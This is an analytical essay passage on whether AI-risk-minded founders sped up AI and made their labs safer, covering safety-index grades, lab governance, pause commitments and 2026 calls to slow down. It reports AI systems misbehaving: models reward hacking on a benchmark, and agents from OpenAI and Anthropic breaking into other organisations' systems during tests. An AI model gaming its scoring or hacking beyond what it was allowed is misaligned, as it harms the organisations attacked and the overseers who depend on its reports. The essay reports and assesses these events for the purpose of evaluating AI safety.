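The table gives a rough estimate for each event. The second row is a published figure, and the others are judgements based on the evidence above.

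| What we remove | Likely delay | What the delay depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's push for scale | A few months to a year | How hard Sutskever would have pushed |
| The GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers | About 6 months (1 to 18) | How close other labs were to the same insight |
| The rumour that hurried ChatGPT | 3 to 4 months | OpenAI's plans for GPT-4 |
| Any chatbot from OpenAI | 6 months to 2 years | How many other companies were willing to release one |
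| Christiano's work on RLHF | 0 to 6 months | Whether Schulman would have done it |
| OpenAI altogether | 1 to 3 years | Whether Google would have scaled up without being shown |

A reasonable estimate is that the founders as a group brought forward the public release of a chatbot as good as ChatGPT by six months to three years. The low end is close to the LessWrong commenter's guess of six months to a year for a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the high end matches the delay in the quiet timeline. Another commenter, replying to Ngo, put the upper limit at two to four years, because organisations with no connection to AI safety had been scaling up neural networks since 2012.

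The estimate depends most on whether Google would have paid for a very large language model before anyone else had shown that it was worthwhile. Google had invented the transformer and had plenty of money, and such models were getting cheaper every year. But Jeff Dean failed to win over Google's leaders before ChatGPT, which suggests that the true figure for 2022 is in the upper half of the range, probably about two years.

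The effect on today's models could be smaller. If the late starter in the example could really grow tenfold a year, a two-year delay would shrink to about three months within four years. But if it grew only sixfold a year, most of the delay would remain.

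## Whether the labs' attention to safety came from their founders

Bringing AI forward by a year or two might have been worth it if the founders' labs were much more careful than the labs that would have existed in their place. We can check this by comparing them with labs whose founders never worried about AI, and by seeing whether the founders kept their commitments once doing so required sacrifices.

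### Nine companies and their grades

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report problems. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, with an A worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7. Each domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

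The table includes three of the six domains. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.

| Company | Risk-minded founder or backer | Overall | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 (C) | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | D |
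| Meta | None known | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | None known | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 (F) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | None known | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

One sentence in the institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ instead of a C, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

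The four companies with a risk-minded founder or backer average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. This gap is weaker evidence of the founders' influence than it looks. xAI, one of the four, scored below the average of the other five. Four of those five are Chinese or French, so they differ from the American-owned labs in much more than their founders' opinions.

Companies also earn credit for sharing the institute's worries. The indicators include whether executives publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company whose founders fear AI would do well on these even if its models were no safer. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global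 AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral ranked last and so had a motive to object, but its objection has merit.

The founders' advantage is smaller where attitudes matter less. On current harms, which the experts judged mainly by test results, real incidents and military work, Z.ai and Alibaba scored only one step below OpenAI and DeepMind. Even in existential safety, the subject that supposedly set these founders apart, no company scored above a D+.

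The institute isn't neutral either. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, was one of its founders, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. But outside experts did the grading, and Musk's donation didn't help xAI's grade. A bigger problem is that the experts relied mostly on what companies publish and couldn't verify it, which gives an advantage to labs that write more about safety.

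Outsiders' tests of the models avoid that problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse than Grok, at 62.8 per cent, though DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. OpenAI's result needs independent confirmation, because Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

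The index's evidence also stops just before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations during tests. These two labs had the best grades. They probably test for hacking more than other labs do and are more willing to report what goes wrong, but their better procedures didn't prevent the breaches.

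### xAI, a careless lab with a worried founder

Few people have warned about AI as publicly or for as long as Musk. He invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, co-founded OpenAI to counter it and asked state governors to regulate the technology. Yet his own lab, xAI, fell from fourth place to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index. The experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had published a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, but crossing a threshold was not tied to any decision about releasing the model. The experts also cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children.

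Musk may have had different fears about AI than Legg or Dario Amodei did. In his emails about OpenAI, he dwelt on who would control AGI, particularly Hassabis. Someone who thinks the main danger is the wrong person controlling AGI would see building it first as the way to keep the world safe, and would think careful procedures that slow the lab down make the world less safe. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he also argued that a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. A founder who believes that has little reason to pay for a large team working on how to control AI.

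xAI also started late and had to catch up. That is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic was small and short of money in 2021 and still did safety research. Anthropic's founders included people who had made such research their work, whereas Musk brought in Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. xAI didn't keep its legal commitment either. It began as a benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

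Musk's recorded reasons for investing in DeepMind and starting OpenAI show worry about AI risk as clearly as anyone's, so it is more sensible to conclude that fear of AI is not enough to make a founder careful than that he was never really worried. Without xAI, the other three labs average 2.32, and the case that founders matter looks much better. But excluding xAI on the grounds that Musk wasn't worried would mean choosing the worried founders by how their labs turned out.

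### Meta, caution without the fear

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called warnings about extinction irresponsible, yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It published a fuller safety framework, did more testing and started paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to make Meta sound careful, and the delay may also have had other causes.

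Still, Meta had good reasons to hold back that had nothing to do with Bostrom. A model that can break into computer systems is a legal and political danger to any large company that sells it. In June, within days of Anthropic releasing a new model, Fable 5, the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. A jury had also found against Meta for $375 million in a case over harm to children.

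This is roughly what happens in the quiet timeline, where companies take up safety work once failures cost them money. Safety work that starts this way comes later, though. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and Meta published one in February 2025, after promising governments at a summit in Seoul that it would. Risk-minded founders may therefore have taken some precautions a year or two before others would have. The difference could matter a great deal if the danger comes quickly. Meta also still got an F on existential safety, where customers and courts are unlikely to complain until it is too late.

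### Size, law, customers and staff

Other differences between the companies could explain the grades. The top three also have some of the most capable models, and a company has little reason to test for weapons risks if its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Wealth explains less, since Meta is far older and richer than Anthropic and its score was half of Anthropic's.

Law seems to raise the lowest safety standards more than the highest. All five companies with published frameworks are American or American-owned, and they face new rules in California, New York and the European Union. The experts thought the grades of the three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation. But Mistral came last, even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest rules.

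Google and Meta are probably the best matched pair. Both are huge advertising companies under the same laws, and both wanted to buy DeepMind, which Google did. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32, a gap of 0.69, compared with 1.13 between the two groups as a whole. I would start from the smaller gap to estimate the founders' effect, though some of it must come from the strong research culture Google already had.

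Customers matter as well. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want a model that behaves predictably. Grok is part of a social network, where an outrageous answer can attract attention rather than lose the company a contract.

The staff's influence is the hardest to separate from the founders', because the founders attract the staff. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, comparing the labs' safety grades understates the effect of Anthropic's founders, because they raised their competitors' grades too. But he names neither the practices nor the companies, and he wasn't present when the companies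 reacted.

Sorting can also make founders look better than they are. Suppose three labs each have 30 careful researchers, and one gets a founder whose reputation for caution attracts 15 from each of the others. That lab now has 60 careful researchers and the others have 15 each, so it looks four times as careful, but the industry has no more careful researchers than before. Something like this happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Whether such a move makes AI safer depends on whether a larger group of careful researchers can do what a smaller one could not, and on how much the labs they leave deteriorate.

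### DeepMind and the board it never got

Following each lab over time avoids some of these problems, since its nationality and its founders' beliefs stay much the same.

When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he negotiated for an independent committee to oversee it. The committee met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk took part. Months later, Musk co-founded OpenAI. The New York Times article on the foundings reports that the committee never met again. Few people had the knowledge and power to oversee DeepMind, and some of those who did could also compete with it.

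DeepMind's founders then tried to secure its independence through its ownership structure. In talks code-named Project Mario, which Mallaby describes, they sought a "3-3-3" board with three directors from DeepMind, three from its parent company and three independents. Neither side could have won a disputed vote without at least two of the independents, so Google would have kept funding a laboratory that it couldn't overrule on its own. It would also have mattered a great deal who chose the independents.

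Google had no strong reason to agree, because it already owned the company. According to the New York Times, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. In 2021 DeepMind told its employees that the talks had ended without a deal. Two years later the merger with Google Brain made DeepMind responsible for the AI in Google's main products, which was nearly the opposite of what the founders had wanted.

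The ban on weapons work, another term of the sale, didn't last either. The index lists Google DeepMind among the companies that gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. The experts also couldn't tell which body inside the company, if any, could stop a release against its executives' wishes. The founders had wanted the committee, and then the board, to do that.

According to Mallaby, Hassabis later concluded that governance structures would fail in a crisis. That is a convenient belief for someone who had tried to get one and failed, although what happened at OpenAI supports it. If he is right, DeepMind's real safeguard was his own influence inside Google, which depends on his health, interest and job. Since August 2026, someone else has made the daily decisions about what to train and release.

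### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders had the formal control that DeepMind's never got. The nonprofit gave up parts of it over ten years.

| Date | Change | What the nonprofit had afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Donors fund a nonprofit with no investors | Everything |
| 2019 | A for-profit arm takes investment, with capped returns | Control, and any profit above the cap |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman and takes him back five days later | The same legal powers, with a mostly new board |
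| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes a business that would run itself | Under the proposal, shares and a charitable role |
| May 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the proposal | Control |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation and the cap goes | The power to appoint directors, and about a quarter of the shares |

The events of November 2023 mattered most, although they did not change OpenAI's legal structure. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and a lab without its staff was worth little. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, so they had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. Any later board would know that employees were likely to respond the same way if it tried to dismiss him.

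The founders' decision in 2015 to set OpenAI up as a charity still had an effect ten years later, after most of them had left and against the wishes of some who remained. It gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's future, and OpenAI withdrew its 2024 proposal after talks with them. The October 2025 terms let a safety committee under the Foundation halt a release, and they require the company's directors to disregard investors' interests when deciding questions of safety. Officials could not have asked the same of Meta because it was never a charity.

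The Foundation's powers only matter if someone is prepared to use them. At the restructuring, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people ran the company and had the power to overrule it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ for governance. Seven months later the grade was a C, though this domain also covers whistleblowing, so the restructuring may not be the cause. The index's experts also objected that OpenAI's executives can override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

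Promises of resources did not last as well as legal structures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to products, and he moved to Anthropic.

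### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside, and alongside their own Trust they adopted a written policy on what the company would do. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

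On 24 February 2026 a new version dropped that commitment. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the danger was low, but passing them didn't show that the danger was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

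Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and politicians to act, but politics in the United States had moved towards competition and growth.

The last reason was that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that kept its promise would then have to stop indefinitely while others carried on. Anthropic argues in the new policy that this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared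 Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In some circumstances, the policy requires outside review of the report.

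One of the index's experts judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse it. Russell went further in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies were now planning to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. That is too strong for Anthropic, since Amodei writes that the company would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely, though no one outside the company can check what he believes.

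The critics are right that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, most obviously because competitors would carry on. Anthropic's founders had left a competitor to start the company, so they must have expected competition well before 2026. By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards it had adopted so far came at a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where safeguards might not. The promise was therefore in force for 29 months, during which it was fairly easy to keep.

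Anthropic's reasons are still serious. A rule that depends on a measurement nobody can make is a bad rule, and it is honest to say so instead of defining the next level so loosely that any model would comply. Anthropic says it considered and rejected that easier option. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as a move away from the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison fits in a way the board member may not have intended, because Ulysses had himself tied up knowing that he would later want to be untied.

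OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause, and the experts noticed that several companies now make strict safeguards conditional on what competitors do. Such a condition is harmless in one company but bad for the group, because if four companies each promise to pause only if the other three do, all four can continue indefinitely without breaking a promise.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that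 Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considers a six-week delay substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

It is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose its position because of the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, and that criticism of it is growing in the AI safety community, which used to be its closest ally. The rise in share price suggests that caution hurt Anthropic less than Amodei implied, at least with investors on that day.

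Anthropic paused briefly nine months after giving up its promise to pause. This is good evidence that its founders still care about safety. It also means the company's caution now depends more on them. A written rule can restrain whoever runs Anthropic later, whereas a voluntary delay lasts as long as Amodei and his co-founders, who control just over half the votes, think it is wise.

### What lasted when the formal controls gave way

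Published safety frameworks have spread furthest. Anthropic says that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its own. OpenAI's came out three months after Anthropic's, in December 2023, and DeepMind's eight months after Anthropic's, in May 2024. Anthropic was not the only influence. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and an evaluation group at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center had been developing the idea of such policies. These other influences came partly from people who feared AI, but not from the labs' founders.

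California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules now require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and GovAI thinks the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for these laws. That influence on the law is probably the founders' most durable contribution to safety, because the laws also apply to companies whose founders never cared about it. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain, though. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

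Companies sometimes meet goals that nobody can enforce. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to match everything that outside participants in Anthropic's bounty programme could find, and it met that target almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Companies also sometimes follow a competitor's example. Anthropic agreed in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and by December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of this, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*.

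Safety teams are less likely to last than documents. All three labs still have them, and the index's experts ranked the three above the other labs on existential safety mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. But OpenAI closed its most ambitious safety team within a year of announcing it, and the people who cared most about the team's work left.

The founders also recruited people who expect their employer to be careful, and some of them object when it isn't. The index's experts noted dissent among DeepMind's staff over military contracts, years after its founders had lost the argument about who would control the lab. They also noted complaints of retaliation there. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and the experts thought that OpenAI's record fell short of its policy.

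Staff can push a lab toward or away from safety, as OpenAI's board discovered when employees sided with Altman. Their expectations help safety most when they are willing to give up money for it and can move to a more careful lab. Anthropic was such a lab for Leike and others at OpenAI, so its founders gave OpenAI's remaining leaders a reason to worry about losing people. They also made it easier to leave for the people most likely to object.

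## How much one person can change, and in which direction

We can't rerun the 2010s without Hassabis or Altman, but economists have measured how much one person matters by studying leaders elsewhere who died unexpectedly while in charge.

### When a leader dies

Leaders usually leave for reasons connected with how things are going. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when an economy is growing, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. So if growth changes when a government falls, the economy may have brought down the government. A leader's death from a heart attack or a riding accident has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is better evidence of the leader's effect.

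*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) applied this idea to countries. Its data covered 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents (Kellogg Insight, *Do Leaders Matter?*). Economic growth shifted around these deaths, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. By analogy, a founder's personal judgement should matter most at a lab where nobody can overrule him.

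Identifying which leaders mattered is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant. Suppose a country's growth varies by about four percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to its leader. The average over a five-year term then has a standard error of 4/√5, or about 1.8 points, so the effect of a leader who added a full point every year would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling data from many leaders' deaths can show that leaders matter in general, but OpenAI has only one history, and it is noisy.

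A leader can be indispensable to close collaborators and still hold back other people in the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in those fields afterwards, but other people published 8.6 per cent more on average. The newcomers' articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living star.

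In 2008 the economist Hans Hvide reported that a founder's death had almost no effect on a young firm's performance. Lien's *Dead Founders* (2008) concluded that founders matter because they spot an opportunity and start something, but that other people can replace them as managers. Becker and Hvide's *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), which used nearly 1,500 deaths, instead found large and lasting damage. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the researchers searched tax records for 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who had owned at least 10 per cent of a firm at the start as an entrepreneur. The death mainly made small firms more likely to close and reduced the growth of larger ones, with an average effect on sales of about 60 per cent.

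Any sudden change of manager might have done the same, so Becker and Hvide also looked at the deaths of managers who had not founded their firms. Those deaths did less damage. The newer result deserves more weight, since Hvide was well placed to confirm his earlier one and didn't.

*Founding teams and startup performance* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2021) describes research, also based on premature deaths, which found that losing an early employee significantly damaged a firm, though less than losing a founder did. The effects were stronger in firms with small founding teams and in those that sell to other businesses. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses but had seven founders, so these findings point in opposite directions about how much it would suffer from losing one of them.

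### Why a death is not a missing founding

All these studies examine the effect of losing somebody already in place so, like departures from the labs, they can't show how much a founder mattered to getting started. The Norwegian records include firms whose founder died but not firms that never opened because a would-be founder took a job instead.

A founder's death can also make the founder look more important to the world outside the firm than they were. Competitors may gain the sales a firm loses, so a fall of 60 per cent could leave customers almost as well off as before. Losing a founder might likewise cripple an AI lab while its researchers do similar work elsewhere.

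### Five days without Altman

OpenAI lost its leader for a few days in November 2023. On 17 November four of its directors, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected Brockman to stay at the company. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected "a seamless transition".

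Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had thought about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg. Newsday reports that Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided in her, and that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

The transition fell apart over the weekend. Brockman left with Altman, and by the end of Monday 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

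The letter is not a reliable measure of how much the staff admired Altman. Employees were still waiting for the money from their share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. Fortune's writer also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Signing had few drawbacks, and refusing must have become awkward once most colleagues had signed. In 2026 Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had worked closely with him and had apparently still signed for his return.

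Microsoft made the threat credible. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that the dismissal surprised him and the directors gave him no clear explanation. He tried to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to keep them from starting a company or joining Google or xAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." Microsoft then announced that it had hired them to run a new AI department, Good Morning America reports. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but Musk's lawyer called Microsoft instrumental in it, according to ABC7 News. Jurors also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors.

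Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

The crisis showed Altman's bargaining power more clearly than his usefulness to OpenAI because, unlike a founder who dies, he could have taken most of the staff with him. Murati might have run OpenAI well if everyone had stayed. If the directors had insisted on their legal right to replace Altman, he would probably have continued working on AI with many of the same people at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit had no say.

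The episode is much less informative about a board that tries to stop something dangerous. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted within their powers but quickly, without warning important stakeholders, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary, and the board that commissioned the review had good reason to want the matter closed. Still, Toner's testimony about a pattern of behaviour is consistent with the summary. Staff who heard only that their chief executive had not been candid had little reason to risk their jobs and shares for the board. They might have reacted differently to evidence of a specific danger.

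### Dividing the credit

Altman might not have returned without the staff's threat, and the threat might have failed without Microsoft's offer. If both were necessary, the staff and Microsoft can each truthfully claim to have brought him back. The same problem of assigning credit comes up with OpenAI's founding.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines a person's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with that person minus its value without them. Suppose founding OpenAI was worth V, and Musk, Sutskever and Altman were each indispensable. Each then has an impact of V, and the three impacts add up to 3V. If either of two people could have founded a lab alone, each has an impact of zero, because the other could have founded it anyway.

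The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both results. It is the average amount a person adds on joining a project, taken over every order in which people could join. Three indispensable people can join in six orders. The last to join adds all of V, and each person is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of V. If either of two people is enough, the first to join adds all of V, and each is first in half the orders, so each gets half.

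Some founders may be harder to replace than others. Suppose OpenAI needed both Altman and Sutskever to open, but would have had a 50 per cent chance of opening without Musk. The table shows how many percentage points each founder adds to its chance of opening.

| Order of joining | Altman | Sutskever | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Sutskever, Musk | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Altman, Musk, Sutskever | 0 | 100 | 0 |
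| Sutskever, Altman, Musk | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Sutskever, Musk, Altman | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Musk, Altman, Sutskever | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Musk, Sutskever, Altman | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 42 | 42 | 17 |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding, but the counterfactual impacts add up to 250, with 100 points each for Altman and Sutskever and 50 for Musk.

The EA Forum's *Shapley values* recommends the method partly because it prevents double counting. For example, a project worth $10 million might need two donors to give $6 million each. If each assumes the other will give, each expects to add $10 million of value for $6 million, and together they spend $12 million on something worth $10 million. Each donor's Shapley share is only $5 million, so both would decline if they used those shares to decide.

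But the Shapley value can also mislead people making decisions. Suppose one donor could fund a whole project for $4 million, and somebody already has. A second donor's Shapley share would still be $5 million, but if she gave $4 million on that basis, she would be paying for something already funded. People deciding what to do are better off working out what would happen if they didn't act, and those who can coordinate should work this out for the group as a whole. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for sharing out credit.

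Shapley shares apply to blame too. Suppose five labs were each ready to release a chatbot that would start a race. Each lab's release would make no difference by the counterfactual test, but each lab's Shapley share of the blame would be a fifth. This fits the common intuition that "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse when the others are using it too.

The Shapley shares still depend on whom we include. If we add Nvidia, whose chips the labs needed, as a fourth indispensable participant in OpenAI's founding, each founder's share falls from a third to a quarter. The founding itself hasn't changed, so a Shapley share doesn't measure how easily someone could have been replaced.

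### Influence without control

V can be negative in these calculations. If founding OpenAI did more harm than good, the founders share the harm in the same proportions. A person can be almost impossible to replace and still have made things worse by his own standards. Musk co-founded OpenAI to counter Google, and later sued it for betraying its mission. Ngo thinks people worried about AI have achieved the opposite of what they wanted often enough to form a pattern.

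Founders have much less control over what comes next, because other people respond to what they do. Suppose a new lab's caution lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, but its success frightens competitors into hurrying, which raises the chance by three. The founder could make every decision inside the lab well and still leave the world worse off. He would also see the reduction more easily than the increase, because the careful work happens in his own lab.

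In the November essay announcing the delay to Anthropic's next model, Amodei makes nearly this calculation for his own company and reaches the opposite answer. He writes that the founders believed Anthropic could make AI across the industry less dangerous than it would have been without them. He expected competitors to copy Anthropic's good practices, and says its record supports the strategy. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

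The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concedes too much. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's approach leads other companies to race towards both safer practices and AI far more capable than people. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's remark that a company can set an example to some extent without leading. The case for staying in front therefore depends on how much more a leader's example is worth than a close follower's, and neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei gives a figure.

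### The calls to slow down in 2026

Founders who helped speed AI up might also be able to slow it down. Several of them tried to in 2026.

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies alone, should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help slow the technology. Both labs endorsed it, according to coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief. Staff had also acted together in 2023, but this time they were asking for caution.

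Both labs then paused some training after their models attacked other organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to disclose one.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

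1. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he thought researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His position is reasonable, but also convenient for someone whose company was growing quickly in 2023.

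The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to do the work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

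OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the choice of evaluators but said the terms didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September, and didn't mention the pledge. The programme is weaker than the original it imitates, but it is still more than OpenAI offered before.

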